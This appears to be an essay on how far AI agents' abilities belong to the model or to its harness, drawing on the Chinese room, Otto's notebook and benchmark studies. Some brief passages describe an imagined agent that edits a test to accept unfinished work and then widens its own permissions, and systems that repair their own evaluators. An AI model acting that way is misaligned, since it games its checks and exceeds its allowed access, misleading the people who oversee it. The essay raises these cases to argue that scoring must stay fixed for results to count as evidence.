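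Lin and colleagues argue that the harness contains general engineering experience, because it raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. These gains show that the harness helps other models, but they came on the same 89 tasks, so they don't show that it helps with other work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the harness raised GPT-5.4's score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though with 12% fewer tokens.

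In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AHE on tasks not used to design the harness. They used 45 tasks from a corrected version of Terminal-Bench to improve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average score on the final test was 63.2% before and after the changes to the harness. When the system had no access to the tests that mark the answers, making five attempts and letting the model pick one raised the average on the full set from 68.2% to 72.3%, while spending the same number of attempts on improving the harness lowered it from 68.2% to 67.4%.

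This is good evidence that part of the original gain was specific to the benchmark. But Wang and colleagues did not fully repeat the original experiment, because they switched off a component that collects ideas from existing harnesses. With 34 tasks, they could also easily have missed a gain of a few points. By contrast, *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that three other models each improved their own harness on three benchmarks, and that all nine pairs of model and benchmark did better on tasks held back from the process. It's unclear why the results differ, since the studies used different models and methods.

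Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the model could change its harness during the task. They ran a harness that people had designed for ARC-AGI-3 on the benchmark's 25 public games. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with the harness fixed, 59.3 when it could update its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write new skills and tools. The models wrote programs to compare successive screens and mark routes. With such tools, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100.

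Systems for everyday work can change themselves in similar ways. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes an agent that saves useful calculations as programs and repeated divisions of labour as descriptions of new helpers. It can reverse each change later, but it cannot rewrite its basic instructions. Karten and colleagues tested Continual Harness, the method behind this design, on Pokémon Red and Emerald.

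### People still chose the goal and the score

A model wrote the route-marking tools in ARC-AGI-3 after encountering the game, so the objection's premise that people broke the task down is false for those tools. The premise is only partly true for AHE. People built a pipeline for building harnesses by writing a long guide that told the editing model what it could change and how to analyse failures, but no person wrote the 1,364-line command-line tool that the pipeline produced.

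A sceptic can reply that people still chose the goal and the score. The instructions for AHE give the success rate of a single attempt as the only target, and the editing model cannot change the program that grades the answers. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) includes the same restriction in its general definition, in which the verifier is read-only and outside the system.

The reply is accurate, and the score does help, since it tells the model which changes to keep. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the premise that breaking the task down was the hard part, because a model now does much of that work. An engineer who meets an employer's target and passes tests that someone else wrote still deserves credit for the design.

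Keeping the scoring method fixed also keeps the score useful as evidence of an agent's ability. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept unfinished work and then gives itself wider permissions. Its score would rise whether or not its ability had improved.

The sceptic's remaining claim is about choosing goals. Success on a benchmark that people selected is no evidence that a system can decide which problems are worth solving or what would count as a solution. Even the scoring is starting to come partly under the system's control. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that edits its own harness, solves the tasks and repairs the software that evaluates the answers. People would need a separate test that such a system could not change to know whether it had improved.

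## The Chinese room and the reply that the whole system understands

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that no computer can understand a language merely by running a program. He imagined himself alone in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in, identifying each symbol only by its shape. The people outside regard the symbols they send in as questions and the ones he returns as answers, but he doesn't know this.

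In time he follows the rules so well that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English. Both sets of answers look equally good to someone outside, but he understands only the English ones.

Searle's immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because the kitchen had burned his hamburger, the program could answer that he did not eat it. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his case against it in two premises and a conclusion:

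1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The journal published the paper with 27 commentaries. The most common objection, which Searle had already heard at his talks, was the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. The philosopher Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processor.

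The reply challenges the second premise. According to strong AI, whatever runs the program understands, and the man can't run it without the book and the paper. His ignorance of Chinese is therefore as irrelevant as the fact that no single neuron understands English.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that supporters of the reply cannot say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that the room understands, but it does not help Searle, who has to show that the room lacks understanding.

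### Memorising the rule book

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors without the room. The whole system would then be in him, yet he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle concluded that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is now just a part of him.

Searle expected some people to say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since it can also be described as processing information.

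Supporters of the virtual-mind reply take up the idea of two subsystems and hold that running the program may create a mind distinct from both the man and the room, much as one games console can run several characters who know different things. David Cole imagines people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe the man. If the same rules also covered Korean, the Korean answers might describe yet another person, who claims to know no Chinese. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't the man, so asking him whether he understands them can't show whether anyone does.

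This objection to Searle's inference works, but it gives little reason to believe in the second mind. A novelist can also answer questions as a character who has a different height and ate a different breakfast, and nobody concludes that the character exists. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out the rules could produce a disembodied understanding that never affects the man's consciousness. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad considers the memorisation answer decisive and dismisses talk of a second mind as ad hoc.

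### Copeland on parts and wholes

A philosopher can reject Searle's inference without believing in a second mind. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland argues that the original version of Searle's argument is invalid because it infers a claim about the whole from a claim about a part. A company's cleaner may never have sold pyjamas to Korea, but it doesn't follow that the company has never sold any there. Likewise, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't entail that the system fails to understand it.

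The memorised version argues from whole to part, because the system is now inside the man. Copeland says this is valid only if Searle assumes that when a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. In Copeland's counterexample, researchers install a theorem-proving program in a small area of a kidnapped man's brain and connect it directly to a keyboard and screen. The man watches the proofs appear but doesn't understand them, so a part of him can prove theorems that he cannot.

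Searle might reply that the man can now prove theorems without knowing that he can. But then the man who memorised the rules might also understand Chinese without knowing that he does, and Searle's argument relies on that man's own report that he doesn't understand it.

Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, finds the kidnapping story wildly implausible. He also rejects Copeland's later analogy, in which an organisation has taxable assets in Japan but its clerk has none. His reason is that the law creates companies so that they can hold assets. Neither objection makes Searle's inference valid, because even one odd counterexample shows that a general principle is false. Searle could still claim that understanding is a special case, but he would need a separate argument for that.

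Damper doubts the memorisation answer because of an ordinary experience. He learned his multiplication tables by rote, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. A person who had memorised the rules for an entire language would be in a situation so unlike ours that it is hard to be as sure as Searle is about what it would be like.

Copeland concludes only that Searle has not proved that the system lacks understanding. He does not claim that the room understands Chinese, and he doubts that Schank's program understood anything. He agrees with Searle that insisting that the system must understand begs the question.

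### A machine that looks up every answer

If the man's ignorance cannot settle whether the system understands, the system's behaviour may not settle it either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up replies in a table. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so a team of people could in principle write a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply stored beside it. It would pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. But Block argues that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because it only retrieves what the team wrote.

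Including the table in the unit doesn't change this verdict. The table contains the sensible replies, but the team thought of each one in advance. Under the authorship test, all the intelligence would belong to the team and none to the machine. So a defender of the systems reply needs a condition on how a whole system produces its answers, because good answers alone don't show that it understands.

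Credit for performance is another matter. The claim that no machine can hold a conversation would be false of Block's machine, however it worked.

Nobody could build the complete machine, because its table would be too large. If the judge types 500 words and has only ten sensible choices for each, the table needs about 10^500 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. So when a real system answers a wide range of unforeseen questions well, that is strong evidence that it uses a more efficient method than looking everything up. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* applies similar reasoning to Searle's room. A Chinese speaker can answer arithmetic questions about any numbers, so a rule book that does the same must contain a method of calculation rather than a list of sums.

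Small lookup machines do exist, such as ARC Prize's harness that replays human solutions. Bare models can retrieve stored answers too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares language models to Block's machine and raises the possibility that GPT-4 achieved many of its feats by inflexibly retrieving stored answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the disguised planning tasks are evidence that it did not solve those tasks by lookup alone.

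Some philosophers see the difficulty of detecting understanding as a problem for Searle instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if machines came to use language as well as people in every context, "real" understanding would be undetectable and irrelevant to what we use language for. Block's machine is a partial answer, because an engineer could open it up and find that it works differently from a person.

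### Which part of an AI system is the man?

The systems reply and AI agents both involve a whole that can do more than one of its parts can alone, so the reply seems to fit agents well. But the room can be matched to a language model in two ways, and "system" means something different in each.

| In the room | If the man is the processor | If the man is the language model |
|---|---|---|
| The man | The chips that do the arithmetic | The trained network |
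| The rule book | The trained weights and the code that runs them | The prompts and the harness |
| The scratch paper | Working memory and the text so far | The context and the memory store |
| The whole room | The bare model | The model with its harness and tools |

Philosophers who discuss language models and the Chinese room mostly have the first match in mind, so the "whole system" they defend or attack is what engineers would call the model alone. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that Searle's story is persuasive because it pictures a fixed rule book whose symbols are unrelated to one another, and that trained networks don't fit this picture. For example, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Kim does not claim that this amounts to understanding.

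On the other side, *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) describes a version of the Chinese room in which the man has only a dictionary of how likely each word is to follow another. It argues that language models, like this man, lack causal models of the world and of what other people intend. The Othello result is a reason to doubt the comparison, because a dictionary of word transitions doesn't represent the board.

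Neither change to the rule book affects Searle's argument much. He meant it to cover any program, and he described a version in which the man operates water pipes that copy the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. With enough time, a person could work out a neural network's next token by hand. The discovery that networks contain maps of game boards makes the systems reply more attractive because it suggests what the understanding might consist of, but Searle would say that the man doing the calculations still learns nothing about Othello.

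A forum post, *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment*, addresses the difference between a model and a system more directly. It interprets the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as holding that the thought experiment rules out sentience in a model that only takes in and produces text, but not in every AI. The post replies that the thought experiment doesn't rule out intelligence even in a language model alone. It acknowledges that some readers dispute this interpretation of Marcus.

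### Tools and memory

Few philosophers seem to have asked whether the systems reply covers a language model with tools or a memory store. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers separates pure language models from what he calls LLM+ systems, which can also, for example, query databases and run code. But he makes this distinction to discuss consciousness.

Searle's 1980 paper can be used to argue that adding memory and tools to a language model would not make it understand. The original room already has a memory store, since the man works with scratch paper and stocks of symbols. The closest objection involving tools is the one Searle called the robot reply, which proposes connecting the computer to a camera and motors so that its symbols have some contact with the world. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more symbols. The output of a web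 search or a test program also reaches a language model as more tokens, so on Searle's view it would add nothing to the model's understanding.

The case in favour could draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1980 reply to Searle, that symbols might have meaning if they had the right causal connections to the world. Fodor argued that Searle had shown at most that a man passing slips of paper is the wrong connection. A coding agent's test results depend on the program it is editing, which is a causal connection of some kind. But Fodor conceded that nobody knew which kind was the right one, so his reply leaves open whether tools provide it.

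### How far the reply works as a precedent

The systems reply supports only the narrow point that an AI system may have a property that one of its parts lacks. The universal computer that Schuurmans made from a language model and a memory is a better example than the room, because we don't need intuition to see that the whole system is universal and the model alone is not.

In that system the model's role does resemble the man's, since a much simpler component could replace it. The man contributes patience but no knowledge of Chinese, so another careful reader could take his place without affecting the answers. In most agents, the model is harder to replace. Lin and colleagues' finished harness, for example, did far worse with a weaker model. A model that finds the faulty line in a program is doing much of the relevant work, and crediting only "the system" would hide this.

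Searle's conclusion was also about understanding, and he assumed for the sake of argument that the room's answers were perfect. It therefore does not support claims that AI cannot plan, remember or repair software, which are usually about performance. A successful test is enough to refute such a claim about a whole system, so the systems reply is not needed.

Copeland's warning about parts and wholes does apply to performance, both when inferring from part to whole and when inferring from whole to part. Searle's original argument has the form shown in the first row below, and his memorisation answer has the form shown in the second.

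| Inference | Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The part cannot, so the whole cannot | A model cannot multiply ten-digit numbers without written working, so no assistant built on it can | The assistant can use a calculator |
| The whole cannot, so the part cannot | No agent solved more than 40% of a set of planning tasks while acting online, so no model inside one could | The best model solved 78% by writing complete plans offline |
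| The part can, so the whole can | GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60% on long inputs by itself, so it will do at least as well in a harness | In one harness it averaged 40.5% |
| The whole can, so the part can | MAKER made over a million moves without an error, so its model can do so in a single run | With one error per thousand moves, a single run would almost certainly fail |

Someone who accepts the systems reply must still grant that the man knows no Chinese, even if the room understands it perfectly. By the same logic, an agent's success at a long task does not show that its model could have done it without the notes, tools or checker, though enthusiasts are tempted to think so.

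## Pen and paper for people, tools for machines

Few people could complete a long task without notes, tools or someone to check their work. An accountant who works out a client's tax with a spreadsheet gets the credit, and nobody objects that the spreadsheet did the adding. Critics of the sceptics see a double standard here, and they argue as follows:

1. We say that people can multiply large numbers or plan a conference, although they use paper, calendars and colleagues to do it.
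2. AI systems use comparable aids, such as reasoning traces, memory files and other instances of a model.
3. Anyone who gives people credit but denies it to AI systems therefore owes a reason.

The premise about people is only partly true, because we don't credit them with everything their aids do. Someone who gets a product from a calculator has found the answer but has not shown that they can multiply. Someone who uses paper still does the multiplying, because the paper only stores the digits.

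The same distinction applies to machines. A reasoning trace is like paper, since it holds intermediate results that the network still has to work out. A built-in multiplication command is like a calculator. A sceptic who allows a schoolchild rough paper but refuses a model its trace is therefore applying a double standard. It is consistent, though, to say that a model with a calculator hasn't shown that it can multiply, because we would say the same about the child. Writing a program to solve an unfamiliar puzzle is a third case, because whoever writes it has to find the method.

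The charge came up often in the dispute over Apple's Tower of Hanoi results. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Zvi quotes the economist Kevin Bryan, who compared the models' task to a problem that would take him an hour with pen and paper. In the Communications of the ACM version of *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Gary Marcus concedes that many people go wrong with eight discs, but replies that this is why we invented computers and calculators. In his newsletter version, he adds that people often fail for lack of memory, and that this shouldn't excuse language models "with gigabytes of memory".

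Those gigabytes belong to the computer that runs the network. The model cannot use them to store the positions of the discs and has only its context for that. Marcus's point about calculators amounts to a demand that AI do better than people, which is reasonable for a product but doesn't show that models lack an ability people have.

The models could write out their working, which is the equivalent of having paper, so the charge of a double standard is not quite right in this case either. They still made illegal moves long before they ran out of room to write. A fair comparison would have people write out the same moves without pegs and discs in front of them, because a physical puzzle shows the player the current position.

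### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, how it behaves on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. English speakers know the grammar, but they occasionally slip and say "swimmed", and most stumble over "The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away" because they run out of working memory.

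In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines. He takes his method from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer, as if surprised.

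Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

Firestone describes three ways to match the conditions, with examples from image recognition. One is to give machines human limitations. Changes too small for people to notice can make a network label a picture of a cat as a dog. But the network receives every pixel exactly, while people see through imperfect eyes. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool the networks also made the cat look more like a dog to people.

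Researchers can also give people a machine's limitations. Some networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

Sometimes a fair test of people and machines needs different materials for each, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a picture but abruptly failed once the patch shrank past a certain size, while networks got worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. The networks also failed abruptly when tested on patches chosen to suit them.

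Firestone found no mismatch that could explain one remaining gap. Nine networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. This gap may not last. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that, contrary to earlier suggestions, networks may not need feedback connections for visual reasoning tasks.

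The danger of the distinction is that a defender could blame every failure on some obstacle, and then no failure would count against competence. Anyone who blames an obstacle should therefore remove it and repeat the test.

### Forty practice trials for people, none for models

In the sentence "The doctors that the cyclist by the trees visits are old," the verb has to be "visits" because its subject is "cyclist", but the plural nouns on either side of "cyclist" make "visit" tempting. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested language models on sentences like this. In the hardest condition, the models did worse than chance and worse than people had done in an earlier study.

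Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the people had completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had seen only the beginning of each test sentence. Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Without examples, Chinchilla also did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. After reading two correct sentences that were simpler than the test sentences and used different vocabulary, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight examples, its error rate stayed below 10% in all conditions.

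A model one-tenth the size also beat the human results when given the same examples. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because none of the test sentences appeared in the training text. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that, after practice, people were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences. However, only 55 people had completed the study.

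The match was still imperfect, because the people looked for errors in Italian sentences while the models chose between two verbs in English ones. The models had also read far more text than any person could. The experiment refutes the claim that transformers cannot handle such sentences, but it doesn't show that they learn grammar as efficiently as people do.

### An idealised human baseline

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends the criticism to neural networks, arguing that sceptics examine the machine's score closely but rarely the human score. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests, where a critic may expect near-perfect accuracy from a network while excusing people's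 errors as slips.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two related biases. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a failure always means the ability is missing, when something else may have caused it. They compare a model that must answer immediately to a student who can't solve an arithmetic problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a successful method because people use a different one. Like Block, they give no credit for looking up stored answers, but they would accept a general algorithm for addition even if no person adds that way.

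What counts as auxiliary is not always clear. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet but much worse when researchers shuffled it. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without a Python interpreter.

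Millière and Rathkopf think trouble with counting could explain the gap, since people also have to keep count but can look back at the alphabet. A sceptic can answer that moving two places along an unfamiliar order is part of applying the rule generally. A test with the interpreter would show whether counting caused the failures, but not whether counting is part of the ability.

Researchers can also set the human baseline too low. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study in which raters called 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, compared with 22% of physicians' answers. The physicians had been replying to strangers on Reddit, so their answers are a poor measure of the best that doctors can do.

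### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers argue that an aid can be part of its user's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

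Clark and Chalmers base their argument on the parity principle, which holds that if something outside the head plays a role we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's cognition. They add conditions so that this doesn't include every book in the library. Otto, who relies on a notebook because his memory is failing, meets them because he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it and trusts it automatically. They also consider requiring that he consciously accepted each entry earlier, but are unsure about this.

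Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. In their example, a pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because a mathematician is using it. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in a notebook mean something only because people agree on how to read them.

Clark replies that his argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto, not just on its connection to him. The notebook doesn't think by itself, but neither does a neuron. He adds that people can think with conventional signs inside their heads, as when they imagine a diagram. Adams and Aizawa can accept this and still insist that something in the system must have meaning of its own. They also point to differences in detail, such as people's better memory for the first and last items on a list, which has no counterpart in a notebook.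 Whether such differences matter depends on how closely two processes must resemble each other to count as the same kind, which the parity principle doesn't settle.

The double-standard charge does not depend on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. If it is, a memory file could be part of an AI system's cognition in the same way. If the notebook is only a tool, so is the file, but Otto still uses the notebook to find the museum.

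### Does a memory file meet Otto's conditions?

The complete log in *PRO-LONG* is a good test case because the paper varies how agents can use it. The log meets the condition of constant availability within a task, but each ARC-AGI-3 game began with an empty one. In the dungeon game NetHack, the agent kept its log over five successive lives. GPT-5.6 did only slightly better with the log than without it in the first life, but its best result over five lives averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. These scores estimate how often human players who get that far go on to win.

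How easily an agent can use its log depends on its tools. With GPT-5.5 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent that could only open and read files scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. Given the full set of tools, the agent scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it.

The log also did work that the context window would otherwise have done. When the researchers made the harness condense the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent without the log did worse, but the agent with it did not. This is close to what the parity principle describes, because an external record did the job of an internal one.

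Automatic trust is the most complicated condition. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of a game, replayed the recorded moves through it and revised the simulator's rules when the predicted boards differed from the recorded ones. It trusted the log and used it to check its own theory. Notes that a model writes itself deserve less trust, because they may contain mistaken guesses. Yet they fit the fourth, doubtful condition better than the log does, since the harness records the boards in the log. Automatic trust is also a weakness, for Otto as well as for the machine, because anyone who can edit the notebook or the file can change what its user treats as true.

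A good memory file can therefore meet the three main conditions for as long as a job lasts. Meeting them doesn't show that the system has a mind, because Clark and Chalmers start with a man who everyone agrees has beliefs and ask how far his mind extends.

### Who invents the aids?

A sceptic can accept that people and machines use similar aids and still point to differences in how they get them. People invent and choose their aids, learn new ones quickly and can say when they need one.

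The ability to invent tools no longer separates people from the best systems of 2026. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could execute code. Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the rules and search for a route. For the more complicated games, it wrote small software libraries. It also invented the shorthand in its notes.

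People supplied the programming language, the log and a place to run code, but not the solvers. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long and does not require a simulator, whereas a rival harness's prompt is around 600 lines long and requires the agent to write and update one. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator anyway for a game in which the player steers two blocks through a maze, and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

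A fair test compares a system with an individual, not with humanity as a whole. Humanity invented its aids, but hardly anyone who uses a calendar invented calendars, and human programmers learn the search method from textbooks. A sceptic's objection that the method came from a textbook would therefore apply to those programmers too.

The evidence on learning new aids is mixed. Adding the log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 by 16 to 21 points, so all three could use it. But developers train models extensively on files and Python, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar tools. Kimi K3 tended to repeat the same faulty edit command until its harness stopped the run, which is evidence of slow learning, since most people would try something else after seeing the same error several times. A better test would give people and models a tool with invented commands and count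 how many attempts each needed to master it.

The sceptic's most promising argument is that people and machines differ in knowing when they need an aid, because these experiments barely test that ability. Astra's decision to write solvers suggests that it can recognise when a program would help, but the tools were already available and using them did not lower its score. People also misjudge when they need an aid. A direct test would make a system choose, before each problem, between answering alone and accepting a score penalty to use a tool. Researchers could then compare its choices with how often it succeeds unaided.

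### Match the aids, or state the difference

In the PRO-LONG runs, the mismatch favours the machine. ARC Prize says its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it describes Astra's results there as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The scoring adds to this advantage, because a program can try thousands of moves in a simulator without any of them counting. People with a laptop might also need fewer moves, but nobody had one in ARC Prize's controlled tests.

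The right match depends on what the claim is about.

| Ability in question | What people may use | Closest match for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying mentally | Nothing | An immediate answer, with no reasoning trace |
| Multiplying with written working | Pencil and paper | A reasoning trace of adequate length |
| Finding the product by any means | A calculator | A tool that runs code |
| Learning a new game unaided | Their own memory | Software that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
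| Learning a new game with a computer | A laptop and a scratch pad | A place to run code and a log |

Test conditions for people and machines rarely match exactly. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm doesn't tire over many trials, and that people cannot set aside what they already know about the world. The practical rule is to match the aids where possible and otherwise to state the difference and the cost.

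For example, the claim "GPT-6 Astra plays these games more efficiently than people" leaves out too much. That result comes from the max-effort run with the Provider Adapter, which preserved Astra's reasoning, whereas the testers had only their own memories. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

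## When models take over the work of the harness

In 2022, people had to prompt a language model to work through a problem in steps. Reasoning models now do this without being prompted. This is an example of absorption, in which a model trained later performs a function that a harness first supplied. Absorption moves the border between model and system, so a true claim about bare models can become false a year later.

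Suppose a harness prompts a model to solve an equation, then prompts it again to put its answer back into the equation and retry if the two sides differ. Developers can run this on thousands of equations, keep the runs that end with the right answer, and train the next model to imitate those runs with the second prompt removed. Alternatively, they can give the model only the equation and reward every response that ends with the right answer, which makes checking more common if it improves the chance of a reward. Either way, the new model checks its answer without being prompted to. The second method works only if the model already checks its answers occasionally, because reinforcement learning can reinforce checking only when it occurs.

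### Training with a harness, then removing it

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model had to name the criminal charge that fits a case description in one task and identify the type of a chemical reaction in another. The harness looked up similar examples with known answers and prompted the model for a draft. It then looked up examples that supported or contradicted the draft and prompted the model for a final answer.

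During training, the model saw only the question and wrote an answer. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, read the same answer together with the examples the harness had found. For each token, the method compared two sets of probabilities:

student: p(next token | question, answer so far)

teacher: p(next token | question, harness's examples, answer so far)

It then adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

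| | Legal charges (F1 score) | Chemical reactions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 30.1% |
| Original model with the harness | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Model trained with the harness, then run without it | 69.5% | 90.8% |
| The same trained model with the harness put back | 68.4% | 83.6% |
| Model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.4% | 90.0% |

The F1 score penalizes both missed charges and wrong ones. Putting the harness back made the trained model worse on both tasks. In one legal case that Zhao and colleagues examined, the harness retrieved examples that clustered around an obvious but incorrect charge.

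Ordinary reinforcement learning without the harness (last row) did almost as well on chemical reactions, so most of the gain there probably came from practising on labelled examples rather than from absorbing the harness. The evidence for absorption is stronger on legal charges, where training with the harness scored 7 points higher.

### From prompts to training

Written working was the first of these functions that models took over. In 2021, researchers at Google had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". In January 2022, another Google group introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt. It raised the PaLM model's score on school word problems from 18% to 57%. That May, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" could be enough without the examples. Neither prompt changed the model's weights.

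OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It solved 74% of that year's AIME problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote out steps on such problems, so the training taught o1 to make good use of a much longer chain of reasoning, as well as making step-by-step prompts unnecessary.

Tool use took a similar path. ReAct, from October 2022, prompted a model with a few examples that alternated between thoughts, actions and results, and the harness carried out the model's actions. In a text game about household chores, its best run completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 45% when the examples left out the thoughts. Toolformer, which Meta published in February 2023, moved some of this work into the model's weights. A model inserted calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools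 into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, then trained the model on the resulting text.

Developers later trained models by reinforcement learning in the environments where they would use the tools. Guo and colleagues call this internalization and list examples for web browsing, general computer use and software repair. One example, WebRL, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on a set of web tasks from about 5% to 42%.

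The third function is criticism. In 2023, systems such as Self-Refine and Reflexion sent a model's answer back to it with prompts to criticise and revise it. These loops helped most when they brought in outside evidence, such as the results of running a program. Without it, they could make results worse, as Kambhampati's group found when GPT-4 rejected its own correct colourings. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. During training, R1-Zero began to stop and re-examine its working within the trace without being prompted to. Its AIME score rose from 16% to 71%, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from checking rather than from longer reasoning in general.

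### What a model of the same size cannot absorb

Zhao and colleagues' harness calls the model only twice per question. The work of more elaborate harnesses is harder for a model to take over. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows this with competition mathematics. The paper's harness collected many solutions from Qwen3-1.7B and had the same model combine them in small groups, then combine the results, until one solution remained. It reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, compared with about 31% for a single attempt.

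They then trained the same model to write out the whole process in one response. With small groups and few rounds, it recovered most of the harness's gain. With larger groups, its accuracy levelled off near 36%, and with three rounds of combining it collapsed. Training with more adjustable weights added only about two points. Starting from a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap.

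Gai and colleagues also prove that some harnesses do work that a single pass cannot. For example, a harness can find out whether one place can be reached from another on a map of N places joined by one-way streets. It queries the model only about whether a street leads directly from one place to another. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, adding to it until it reaches the destination or runs out of streets. This takes at most N² queries, or 10,000 for a map of 100 places, and each answer is a simple lookup.

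A model that takes over the harness's work must determine from the map whether a route exists. This problem is complete for NL, the class of problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory if it may guess and then check. If NL is not contained in TC0, as most theorists believe, then no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for maps of every size in one pass, or even with a trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

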